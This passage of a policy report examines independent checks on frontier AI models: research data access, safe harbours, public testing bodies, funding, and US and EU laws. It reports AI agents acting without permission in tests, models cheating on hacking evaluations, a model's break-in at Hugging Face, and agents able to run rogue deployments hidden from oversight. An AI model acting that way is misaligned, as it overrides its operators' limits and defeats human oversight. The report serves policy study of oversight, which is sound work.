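For non-public data, a regulator decides, and researchers have so far had no more success. DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026) is a team's account of applying for TikTok's data on 28 October 2025, the first possible day. The Irish regulator replied on 19 February that the application had failed five of seven conditions. It said, among other things, that the team had not adequately shown its independence from commercial interests, its data security or its need for so much data. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on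 data access for vetted researchers* (2026) says that regulators are writing guidance for applicants. The system is new, and later applicants will know more about what regulators expect, but nearly a year without an approval is too long to study a product that changes every few months.

### What the European rules could reveal about chatbots

These rules now reach AI. AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, filed one of the first requests for non-public data, to learn how many people still visit websites after a Google search and how many just read the AI-written summary. On 31 August 2026 the Commission classified ChatGPT as a very large search engine because it can search the web, and OpenAI must comply with the extra duties from January 2027. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, expect researchers to be able to request data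 on risks such as harm to elections, children and mental health. They say it is unsettled whether the duties cover chats that don't involve a search.

All the successes up to mid-September came through the route to public data, but that route may be of little use for ChatGPT because conversations with a chatbot, unlike posts on X, are private. Researchers would need the other route to find out how often ChatGPT gives bad advice to people in distress. Whether the law applies also depends on the number of users, so it would probably not have covered the unreleased model that broke into Hugging Face.

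### Safe harbours and reporting flaws

Longpre and colleagues proposed a safe harbour, which would protect good-faith researchers from lawsuits and account bans without a new law. An AI company would promise not to sue researchers who follow its published rules, and to make reasonable efforts not to penalise their accounts. If it suspended an account by mistake, it would restore the account through a transparent appeal. In return, researchers would test only the systems the rules cover, avoid harming users, and stop and report at once if they came across private data. They would report flaws promptly and usually keep the details confidential for 90 days to give the company time to fix them.

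In 2024 Anthropic and Meta had safe harbours for conventional security research, such as breaking into accounts, but each reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. A researcher whose findings embarrassed the company therefore had little assurance of protection. After reading a draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to research on model vulnerabilities and academic research on model safety, though the exact scope remained unclear. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* reports that none of the seven developers in the study offered comprehensive protection.

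In January 2026 the security company HackerOne published a standard safe harbour for AI research that any organisation can adopt (HackerOne, 2026). Adopters agree to treat good-faith testing as authorised and to refrain from legal action, according to Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing*. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* explains that the safe harbour also covers people who study safety and unexpected behaviour. The standard should spare companies from writing their own terms, but a company that fears what researchers would find can decline to adopt it.

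A company's promise cannot prevent prosecutors from charging a researcher. The US Justice Department announced in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research, but Longpre and colleagues think the law may have to be changed to protect researchers from criminal charges. Brundage and colleagues want both policymakers and developers to create safe harbours only for people who follow established good practice, so that careless testers remain liable for damage they cause.

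Researchers also need somewhere to send what they find. OpenAI invites outsiders to report security flaws and pays rewards for some of them. This works well for a bug in one company's website, but less well for a trick that defeats several companies' safeguards, because a report to OpenAI doesn't help Claude's users unless someone passes it on. The public also doesn't learn about the problem if the report stays private. A publication deadline, such as the usual 90 days, gives the company a reason to fix the flaw and lets others check that it did.

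Several developers run researcher access programmes, which offer free or discounted use of released models or a deeper look at them. These help with cost, but the company chooses who gets in. Longpre and colleagues report that researchers had a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI improved their chances, and programmes often did not tell applicants they had been rejected. Longpre and colleagues suggest letting universities, nonprofits or a public computing programme approve researchers instead. Each institution would issue traceable access keys and answer for any misuse. The University of Michigan has played a similar role for research on Meta's data. Companies could still refuse to work with the institutions of their harshest critics, so the scheme would need a broad list of partners that the companies did not choose alone.

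### Misuse, privacy and trade secrets

A criminal could claim to be a researcher to avoid a ban. Longpre and colleagues reply that a safe harbour protects only those who can later show they followed the rules, and that malicious use would stay illegal. They add that existing bans mostly deter honest people, since criminals ignore them. Their argument is convincing for research on bias or copyright, where a mistake does limited damage. It is less convincing for research on biological weapons, because a later investigation cannot take back instructions someone has already obtained. For those tests, it seems reasonable to require advance approval from someone other than the company.

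The privacy objection is more serious for chatbots than it was for public posts, because people tell chatbots about their health and their marriages. The DSA requires researchers to disclose their funding, protect personal data and request only what they need. According to Matheson's *Article 40(4) Of The Digital Services Act*, a company can ask the regulator to amend a request, with mediation if they disagree, and the regulator can withdraw access at any time. Researchers could answer many questions about ChatGPT without anyone reading users' conversations. For example, OpenAI could count how many chats mention suicide and how many of the replies suggest a helpline, and researchers could check the counting method on invented chats.

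Even ordinary questions to a model can reveal trade secrets. Goyal and colleagues note that people have used public interfaces to extract training data and to copy a model's abilities into another model. They suggest that a company unwilling to reveal its model's internals could offer auditors more queries or computing power instead. In their simulations, this exchange worked well for measuring unfair treatment but poorly for detecting manipulated answers. More queries also make copying easier. The company could reduce this risk by raising query limits only for named projects approved by a university or another outside body.

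## What public evaluation bodies have found, and who should pay for evaluation

Governments can test AI models that independent researchers never see, including unreleased ones. Developers voluntarily give the British and American governments this access, while European officials can demand it by law.

### Three public bodies

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), set up in 2023, has more money than any other public body that tests frontier models. Mint's *AI oversight* reports that it received £240 million from the government in 2025 and has an annual budget of about £66 million, so the larger sum presumably covers several years. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the government announced another £120 million in October 2026. AISI tests models by agreement with developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, often using versions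 without the restrictions placed on public releases. Eastern Eye reports that AISI does not approve or ban models. If a company gave AISI too little time for testing, AISI could complain but could not insist on more.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department. In 2026 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* adds that a government loan brings this year's total to about $15 million. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has almost six times as much funding and more than three times the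 staff. Developers work with the American centre voluntarily, and neither the industry nor the rest of the government has to act on its findings.

The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, had more than 125 staff in 2025, though many work on policy and research funding rather than testing. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint outside experts to do so, restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines. But it has less of a testing record than the British institute, and it is best known for a code of practice for developers.

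| | UK institute | US centre | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | About £66 million a year, plus £120 million announced in October 2026 | $10 million a year, plus a temporary loan | Part of the Commission's budget; about €9 million offered in 2025 for outside technical help |
| Staff | More than three times as many as the US centre | Six small teams, none of them hiring in September 2026 | More than 125 in 2025, including many who do not test models |
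| Legal power over developers | None | None | Can demand information and access, restrict models and impose fines |
| Access to models | By agreement, often with safeguards off | By agreement, often with safeguards off | By legal right |

### What the British institute has found

In the two years to December 2025, AISI studied more than 30 frontier systems, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It found some way around the safeguards of every system it tested, but the safeguards were improving. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reports that AISI's testers once needed only minutes to find a "universal jailbreak", a general method of getting past a model's safety rules, but needed several hours for a later generation of models. Such findings are useful because a company that can measure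 its own progress still cannot easily compare its safeguards with a rival's.

AISI has also helped a developer repair a product before release. In May 2025 its testers began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against help with biological weapons, including those on ChatGPT agent, which was due out that July. OpenAI says that the testers reported ways past the safeguards, that it made repairs before the launch, and that the testers then attacked again. This account is more convincing than most self-reports because the testers could check whether the old attacks still worked. The product could still be misused after the repairs, since AISI could only report the weaknesses it found.

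The institute kept finding such flaws in 2026. Transformer notes that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that the American centre found. Companies write these cards and may leave out some of what either body told them. Still, the difference fits AISI's larger staff and budget.

AISI relies on developers for access, but it has still published unwelcome results about them. In September 2026 it reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked the software supply chain without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Such attacks tamper with software that other people rely on.

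On 1 December, AISI published results showing that two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and AISI's hardest test of this kind. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had spent five months building the network and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. A technical fault unrelated to the model ended GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run early. The computing for a typical run cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

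The conditions favoured the models in several ways. A setup error gave them more access to the network's internal systems than AISI had intended, although they had no login details. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards, and the network had automated defences but no security team. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that the network was small and did not use cloud services, unlike the networks of most real organisations. But AISI regards the result as a minimum, since a bigger budget or human guidance might have improved it.

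According to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*, the result supports OpenAI's own rating of both models as "Critical" in cyber. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated one level lower, failed every time, so the test separated the models as OpenAI's ratings did. But OpenAI had made two claims about Astra in September: that it was "Critical" in cyber, and that its safeguards were good enough for release. The test bears only on the first, because AISI switched the safeguards off. Astra had also been released three months earlier.

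People other than the developer could still act on the finding. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to revisit their risk assessments, while warning that the test did not prove AI could reliably break into any well-defended company. A government institute can pass a finding directly to the officials who advise hospitals and banks, so a check is more likely to prevent harm even if the developer changes nothing.

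AISI has also had a serious accident. In a hacking test in July 2026, AI agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the internet in 10 of 122 runs, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the rest. AISI disclosed the incident, tightened its security and published an investigation into why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did. Someone outside AISI should investigate too, by the same standard that applies to OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in. Anyone weighing the benefits of a check should also count the harm that testing can cause.

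AISI's measurements also have limits, and public testers have to solve the same scientific problems as private ones. AISI found models cheating in all of its tests of hacking ability, which can make a model look more capable than it is. It also found that models do better with more computing power, so a test that sets a low limit on it can make them look less capable than they are.

### How Washington redirected its testers

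By May 2026 the American centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. A single system can need several evaluations, so the centre had not necessarily done more than AISI. Transformer describes the centre's technical staff as among the best in Washington. The centre's problems in 2026 were mostly political and financial.

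In April the White House removed the centre's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, within days of his arrival. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. On 5 May the centre announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, but the Commerce Department removed the announcement from its website within a week, as reported in Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). In June, officials told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while the government carried out a new executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

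The ban on publishing was apparently not complete. NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) links to an assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June. In July AISI published its joint assessment with CAISSI of another Chinese model, Kimi K3. These reports may help Americans who are considering using a Chinese model, but they don't cover the risks of ChatGPT or Claude.

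The centre's private work also seems to have had little influence. When the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, the centre had apparently tested the model only days before Anthropic took it offline. Transformer reports that the tests had little effect on the decision, which depended more on a struggle among people with influence over the president. Even good tests could do little to reduce risk if the people making decisions ignored them.

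By November the centre had no permanent head, and officials had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, according to two anonymous former officials quoted in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Critics fear the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Even then, the public would need to see the findings to know whether anyone had softened them.

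The centre's official duties also conflict. NIST describes it as the industry's main contact in government and asks it to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other countries. A serious problem with an American model could give those countries a strong argument for such regulation, so the centre would have a reason to play it down.

A bill before Congress would give the centre $20 million a year and write its role into law. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will eventually need about $100 million, and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, agreed that it could use more resources. Kratsios told Congress that it is hard to recruit people who could easily earn more at a company. In September, however, NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* listed all six of the centre's teams as not hiring. More money would help with salaries, but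 it would not by itself let the centre publish.

OpenAI has lobbied for a stronger centre. It may want better testing, but it may also prefer working with technical staff it knows to dealing with security agencies that might replace them and delay its releases.

### What the large sums pay for

METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest $1 billion over five years in their work together. The big technology companies spend far more on capital projects such as data centres. Fortune reported in October that Alphabet, Google's parent company, planned to spend up to $205 billion on them in 2026.

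| Organisation | Sum | What it represents | Why it is hard to compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | $71 million | Money that donors have committed | METR could spend it over several years |
| Anthropic and Accenture | $1 billion each | What they expect to invest over five years | Plans can change, and not all of it need pay for independent checks |
| UK institute | About £66 million a year | Annual budget | It also pays for research, tools and grants |
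| US centre | $10 million a year | Money from Congress | It also pays for work on standards and foreign competition |
| Alphabet | Up to $205 billion | Planned capital spending in 2026 | Most of it has nothing to do with safety |

These sums cover different periods. Spread evenly over three years, METR's $71 million would be about $24 million a year, more than twice the American centre's usual budget. Anthropic and Accenture would each invest an average of $200 million a year, 20 times the centre's budget, but that would not necessarily buy 20 times as much scrutiny. An audit needs people who are free to criticise the company, and spending on better internal tools doesn't provide them.

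Many headline totals also include spending on things other than evaluation. MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B ‘Minibus’ Funding Deal* reports $55 million for AI research at NIST in fiscal 2026, but no more than $10 million of that was for the centre. techUK's *Budget Bytes* reports that Britain's autumn budget included more than £700 million for AI, of which £120 million was for AISI.

Gifts of computing power complicate the totals further. OpenAI and Anthropic will give Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab up to £200 million in model access and credits, while the government is putting in £100 million. The credits probably cost the companies less than their face value, and the lab could come to depend on two developers whose models raise some of the risks it will study.

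It makes more sense to base evaluation budgets on the cost of adequate checks than on capital spending, because a new data centre does not necessarily require more safety tests. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a high-assurance audit would cost several million dollars a year. At $5 million each, auditing all nine developers in the Future of Life Institute's index would cost $45 million a year, which is about half of AISI's budget and a tiny fraction of what the largest companies spend on AI. Shortages of qualified people and reliable methods are more serious obstacles to such audits than the cost.

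### Who could pay for checks

Each way of paying for evaluation gives someone other than the evaluator some influence over it.

| Who pays | Who chooses the evaluator | Main source of bias | If the money stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company directly | The company | Evaluators want the next contract | An unwelcome check can simply end |
| Philanthropy | Donors choose whom to support, but the company chooses whom to admit | Donors' interests, and the need to keep access | The evaluator shrinks or looks for money from companies |
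| A pooled industry fund | The fund's managers | Members all benefit from mild findings | A member can leave and weaken the fund for everyone |
| A compulsory levy | A public agency, if the law says so | Industry or politicians may influence the agency | Checks shrink if the levy brings in less or lawmakers repeal it |
| Insurers | The insurer | Insurers care most about losses they would have to pay for | Companies without cover may go unchecked |
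| Taxpayers | A public agency, which may also do the tests itself | Politicians' interests | Skilled staff leave, and companies go back to checking themselves |

Direct payment by the developer is the easiest to arrange and makes the company bear the cost of checking its own product. But Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* quotes California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who says evaluators tell her they have to be careful "because we want them to let us back in." Rif Saurous of METR described the same "soft pressure" to a California Senate hearing, according to CalMatters. METR takes no fees, so changing how evaluators are paid would not remove this pressure unless they were also guaranteed access.

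In November 2026 an expert panel convened by Governor Gavin Newsom recommended that California consider having state officials assign evaluations to auditors, so that AI companies no longer hire their own. The state would license the auditors and could revoke the licence of any that lost their independence or lacked the skills. The proposal resembles the system that led pollution auditors in Gujarat to report more honestly, although the Gujarat researchers also used repeat checks and a fixed fee. If California assigned auditors but let companies negotiate the fee, a company could still underfund an audit it didn't want.

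Philanthropy has paid for some of the most informative work so far. Donors funded METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the finding that AI agents at these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. They could not have hidden a large one if the company had actively looked for it. No single company could have reached this conclusion about all four, and none had a strong commercial reason to pay for the study.

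However, donors choose which problems to study. Those who worry most about catastrophes will tend to pay for research on them, while privacy or discrimination may get less attention. Donors can also change their minds. Koivula and Tlaie call philanthropic support too unpredictable and too small to sustain independent assessment.

One proposal is for companies to pay 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a shared fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Based on figures available in 2025, each leading company would have paid roughly $10 million to $50 million, about what a large American company pays for its financial audit. If all of Alphabet's planned capital spending for 2026 counted, it would owe up to about $100 million. This is more than the audits alone are likely to cost, even at high assurance, so a lower rate might be enough.

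Koivula and Tlaie want an independent nonprofit to run the fund. It would rotate assessors who worked with a single company and give them a protected way to report interference. They suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, provide the first money. If membership stayed voluntary, a company expecting bad results could refuse to join, and the founders might appoint managers who would not embarrass them. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants governments to contribute to the fund as well, an idea Anthropic has endorsed.

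A levy would raise money in a similar way, but companies would be legally required to pay and could not leave. The US accounting oversight board already gets most of its money from compulsory fees on public companies and brokers. Lawmakers could base an AI levy on company size, which would burden start-ups less than a flat fee. They would also need to prevent the money from being diverted, since a levy can raise plenty of money even when the government has little interest in safety.

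Insurers might offer lower premiums to companies that passed a thorough assessment. Like the early boiler insurers, they would have good reason to insist on a competent assessor. But Koivula and Tlaie point out that AI risks can be global and affect many people at once, unlike most car accidents. An insurer whose payout was capped at $500 million would have little reason to pay for a test that mattered only in a $20 billion disaster. Stronger liability laws would make companies want more cover, but insurers would still have to be willing to sell it.

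Taxpayers have the strongest reason to pay for work that everyone can use. AISI has published its testing platform, Inspect, and other tools that private evaluators can adopt. METR has published its own platform, Hawk, which at least one government unit uses. A routine audit of Google or OpenAI needs no tax money, since a levy could make the company pay without letting it choose the auditor. However they fund audits, governments also need some staff of their own who can tell a good audit from a bad one. Otherwise officials would have to take the word of auditors or companies.

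Paying for routine audits with a levy, and for evaluation methods and public testers with taxes, would deal with the main conflicts of interest, but both sources of funding would depend on politicians. The American centre's experience shows that an administration can silence a public tester without cutting its budget. It would therefore help to keep funding some evaluators through philanthropy, and to require public testers by law to publish as much as they safely can.

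### Public computing and public models

Some public spending on AI is meant to help researchers rather than check companies. For example, California plans to build CalCompute, a public computing cluster meant to give people fairer access to the resources needed for AI. Newsom's panel recommended funding it with a surcharge on the fees AI companies pay auditors. The incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, supported funding for CalCompute during his campaign.

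The audit surcharge probably would not raise much. If companies paid for ten audits a year at $1 million each, a 20% surcharge would raise $2 million for CalCompute. Raising $100 million would require a surcharge of 1,000%. A surcharge would also make audits more expensive, which would discourage companies from buying more thorough ones. If California wants the AI industry to pay for public computing, a charge based on revenue or capital spending would raise more money without that effect.

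The National AI Research Resource gives researchers access to computing power, data and AI models. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds research, launched it as a pilot in January 2024 with other agencies and private partners. In 2023 a federal task force estimated that a full version would cost $2.6 billion over its first six years, more than 40 times what the American testing centre would receive over the same period at $10 million a year. Kelley (2026) reports in *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure* that NSF launched a new operations centre in September 2026 to widen access to computing and other resources.

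Public computing could make academics less dependent on companies, for instance when a university wants to test a large open-weight model. Hatheway imagines a network of independent institutes with their own computing power and secure funding from governments and philanthropists. But computers alone would not have let anyone examine OpenAI's training logs or interview its staff. Most users of a shared cluster will have other interests, such as medicine or climate research, so a government that wants more safety research from it would have to reserve some computing time for evaluation.

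Governments can also fund the development of AI models. In 2025 Swiss public universities released Apertus, a language model with public weights and training data. Researchers can use it to study how particular data affect a model's behaviour, which they cannot do with Claude or ChatGPT. A public model might also serve users or languages that companies neglect. These are reasonable aims, but money for a public model should not count as money for checking private ones, because people would learn very little about whether Astra's safeguards work from knowing that Apertus is safe. A government that built a frontier model would also be a developer, so its safety claims would need outside checks for the same reasons OpenAI's do.

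## What laws and voluntary agreements require

No American law now in force requires frontier developers to let outsiders test their models. State laws mostly require companies to publish documents, report serious incidents and not retaliate against whistleblowers, and officials depend on the companies for most of their information. Illinois will require outside audits from 2028, and California's government wants to go further. European rules are already stricter.

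| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | Illinois's AI Safety Measures Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main companies covered | Revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations | The same, if computing for the model cost over $100 million | The same as California | Developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations, whatever their revenue |
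| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Outside assessment | Companies must disclose it but need not have it | Probably the same | Annual audit from 2028 | Usually required by the code, with exceptions |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
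| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general | AI Office |

### What companies must publish

The law firm Cooley's briefing *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups the California and New York laws with parts of the EU AI Act because they all mainly require developers to assess and disclose their own risks. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), for example, requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. With each new model, the developer must also publish a summary of its tests for catastrophic risk and their results, either in a system card or separately.

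SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without real human oversight, or escaping control. The definition would not cover a chatbot that gave thousands of people slightly bad medical advice.

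Companies write their own frameworks, and SB 53 sets no minimum level of safety. But a company can now be fined for breaking its published framework. It can still weaken the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so SB 53 would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause.

The law also bans false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. This addresses dishonesty better than carelessness, which is what David Robinson criticised OpenAI for. A company that tested its model poorly but described the tests accurately could be within the law. Companies may redact trade secrets and sensitive security information, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

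Only the attorney general can enforce these rules in court, and the fines are small for companies of this size. In the earlier invented example, a safety test cost a company $50 million in delay. If the company's framework promised that test, the company could skip it, pay the maximum fine of $1 million for one violation and still be $49 million better off, as long as nothing went wrong and its reputation survived. Under European rules, a company with revenue of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million.

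*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes California's SB 53 as a way to let companies choose how to manage risks while government bodies verify their claims. The law does much more to give companies that choice than to provide for verification, and it doesn't give any state agency the right to test a model or inspect a company's logs. Ziosi and colleagues, one of whom has since joined Anthropic, accept that California needs to strengthen evaluation and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

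All three state laws use the same computing threshold, which is easy to apply but could miss a dangerous model that a company trained efficiently. California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions each year, starting by January 2027.

The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" at a tenth of the American threshold. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A code of practice explains how, and companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply. Signatories send detailed safety reports to the AI Office but have to publish summaries only where these would help to assess or reduce the risks. European officials can therefore learn more than Californian ones, but the European public may get less information than an American system card contains.

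### Reporting incidents

SB 53 gives developers 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. If anyone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours for ordinary reports (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

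The definition of an incident matters more than the deadline for reporting one. In California, theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts as an incident only if someone dies or is injured. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts. So does a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception makes a catastrophe materially more likely and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

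The break-in at Hugging Face apparently injured nobody and presumably did far less than $1 billion of damage. SB 53 would therefore have required OpenAI to report it only if the agents' behaviour amounted to the kind of deception the law covers, which is open to dispute. OpenAI told the public the day after it linked its agents to the attack, so a shorter deadline would have made no difference. Reports of earlier incidents would have been more useful. Staff had seen an agent reach the internet without permission in late May, but SB 53 probably did not require OpenAI to tell anyone about that.

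Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The default is every three months, but a company can set another reasonable schedule. The summaries cover risks that customers can't test for themselves, though each company writes its own. The public will see little of this information, because SB 53 exempts both these summaries and incident reports from California's public records law. From January 2027 the office must publish an annual, anonymised account of incidents, which may show how many there were but not which companies had them.

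### Protecting employees who report dangers

SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. They can report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law, to the attorney general, a federal authority, their managers, or colleagues with the power to investigate. The company cannot punish them for reporting or use a contract to stop them. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

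That is a demanding standard, but the list of people to whom employees can report does not include outside evaluators or journalists. Tomek Korbak says OpenAI told him it had dismissed him over how he communicated with METR. Whatever happened in that case, these protections would probably not cover an employee who told METR about a danger, though they would cover one who told the attorney general. Other employees who report violations of the law have some protection under an older California statute.

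Large developers must also let these employees raise concerns anonymously inside the company and give them monthly updates on any investigation. CalMatters reported that Governor Newsom's expert panel recommended extending the protections to contractors and former employees. Former employees have been among the best sources on what happens inside OpenAI.

### Whether outsiders have to check

Outside evaluation is less compulsory under these laws than news reports can make it sound. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe its approach to using outside assessors and disclose how far they were involved with each new model. A developer that used none could apparently comply by saying so. Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act* explains that California considered requiring audits and a "kill switch" for some models but left both out of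 the final law.

Accounts conflict on whether New York's RAISE Act requires an audit. WTTW's *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026) reports that New York requires a single audit when a developer first becomes large enough to fall under the law. Levi and colleagues and the law firm DLA Piper (2026) both say that only Illinois requires an audit. The lawyers are more likely to be right, since they were comparing the laws for clients who have to obey them.

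In Illinois, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. The auditor must have technical expertise in frontier AI safety. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the developer must give the auditor everything it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of the documents the developer publishes. The auditor then reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, explains any failures and recommends improvements. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. It faces the same fines for skipping the audit as for failing to report an incident.

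This is a much stronger check than SB 53 offers. An auditor with those powers could settle factual questions, such as whether a company had monitored the training runs it claimed to. But the auditor checks compliance with the law, and the law lets developers write their own frameworks, so a company with an undemanding framework could still pass. Illinois can charge developers fees to cover the scheme's running costs, but each company still chooses and pays its auditor. WTTW reports that Anthropic supported the bill and sent representatives to the signing.

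Companies that sign the European code must have qualified independent evaluators test any model that poses systemic risk, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has searched for suitable evaluators and found none. The second exception is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but a company could use it to avoid independent testing by starting its search late or offering evaluators only a few days. The AI Office would have to judge whether the search was genuine.

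### The White House accord

The six companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 agreed to outside checks long before Illinois will require them. They also committed to internal safety controls, an internal team to check that the controls work, and a committee of independent board members to oversee the arrangement. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, although President Trump called it morally binding. The accord leaves open the possibility of making these steps law later, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

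On 3 December, the companies agreed to deadlines with the president's AI task force. Under the White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company is to form its internal team and hire its outside auditor by 31 December. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by then. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

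The accord is only about a page long, excluding signatures. The auditor reports to a committee of the company's board, and none of the four commitments requires the company to publish the auditor's findings. Each company also chooses its auditor and could pick a firm it has other business with, as Anthropic did when it first brought in Accenture.

Several of the practices were already common among the signatories (Deutscher, 2026, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*). That limits how much the accord is likely to change at Anthropic or OpenAI. It could matter more at xAI, which has disclosed very little about its safety work. Companies that did not sign have no commitments under it. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but did not sign (Hindustan Times, *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*).

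The government has a separate voluntary process for reviewing frontier models, based on an executive order of 2 June. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president to publish the terms. Outsiders can't tell how much passing the review means without seeing its terms.

### How independent verification organisations would work

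In 2019, Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark set out an early version of independent verification, which they called a regulatory market. A government would set a target, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and license private regulators to achieve it. Companies would have to hire a licensed regulator but could choose which one. The regulators would write the detailed rules and compete to find better and cheaper ones. The government would check their results and withdraw the licences of those that failed.

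This makes good sense for self-driving cars, because the government can count crashes. It is harder to apply to AI-assisted pandemics. A lenient regulator and a strict one could both go years without a pandemic, so the government would not know whose licence to withdraw.

California's SB 813, signed on 9 September 2026, began as a fairly ambitious version of this approach. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), early drafts would have had the attorney general approve verifiers for renewable three-year terms. The verifiers would have certified AI models and withdrawn certificates from those that fell short. If a certified model hurt someone, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim could show otherwise.

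Legislators removed most of this. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to decide how verifiers qualify and how they lose their status. No AI company has to hire one. In a lawsuit, a court can consider that a model passed an audit, but this does not settle the case. The change removed a strong incentive for companies to take part, but it also protected victims, who might otherwise have had to overcome a certificate from a lenient verifier.

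| | Hadfield and Clark's model | Early draft of SB 813 | SB 813 as signed | Newsom's panel |
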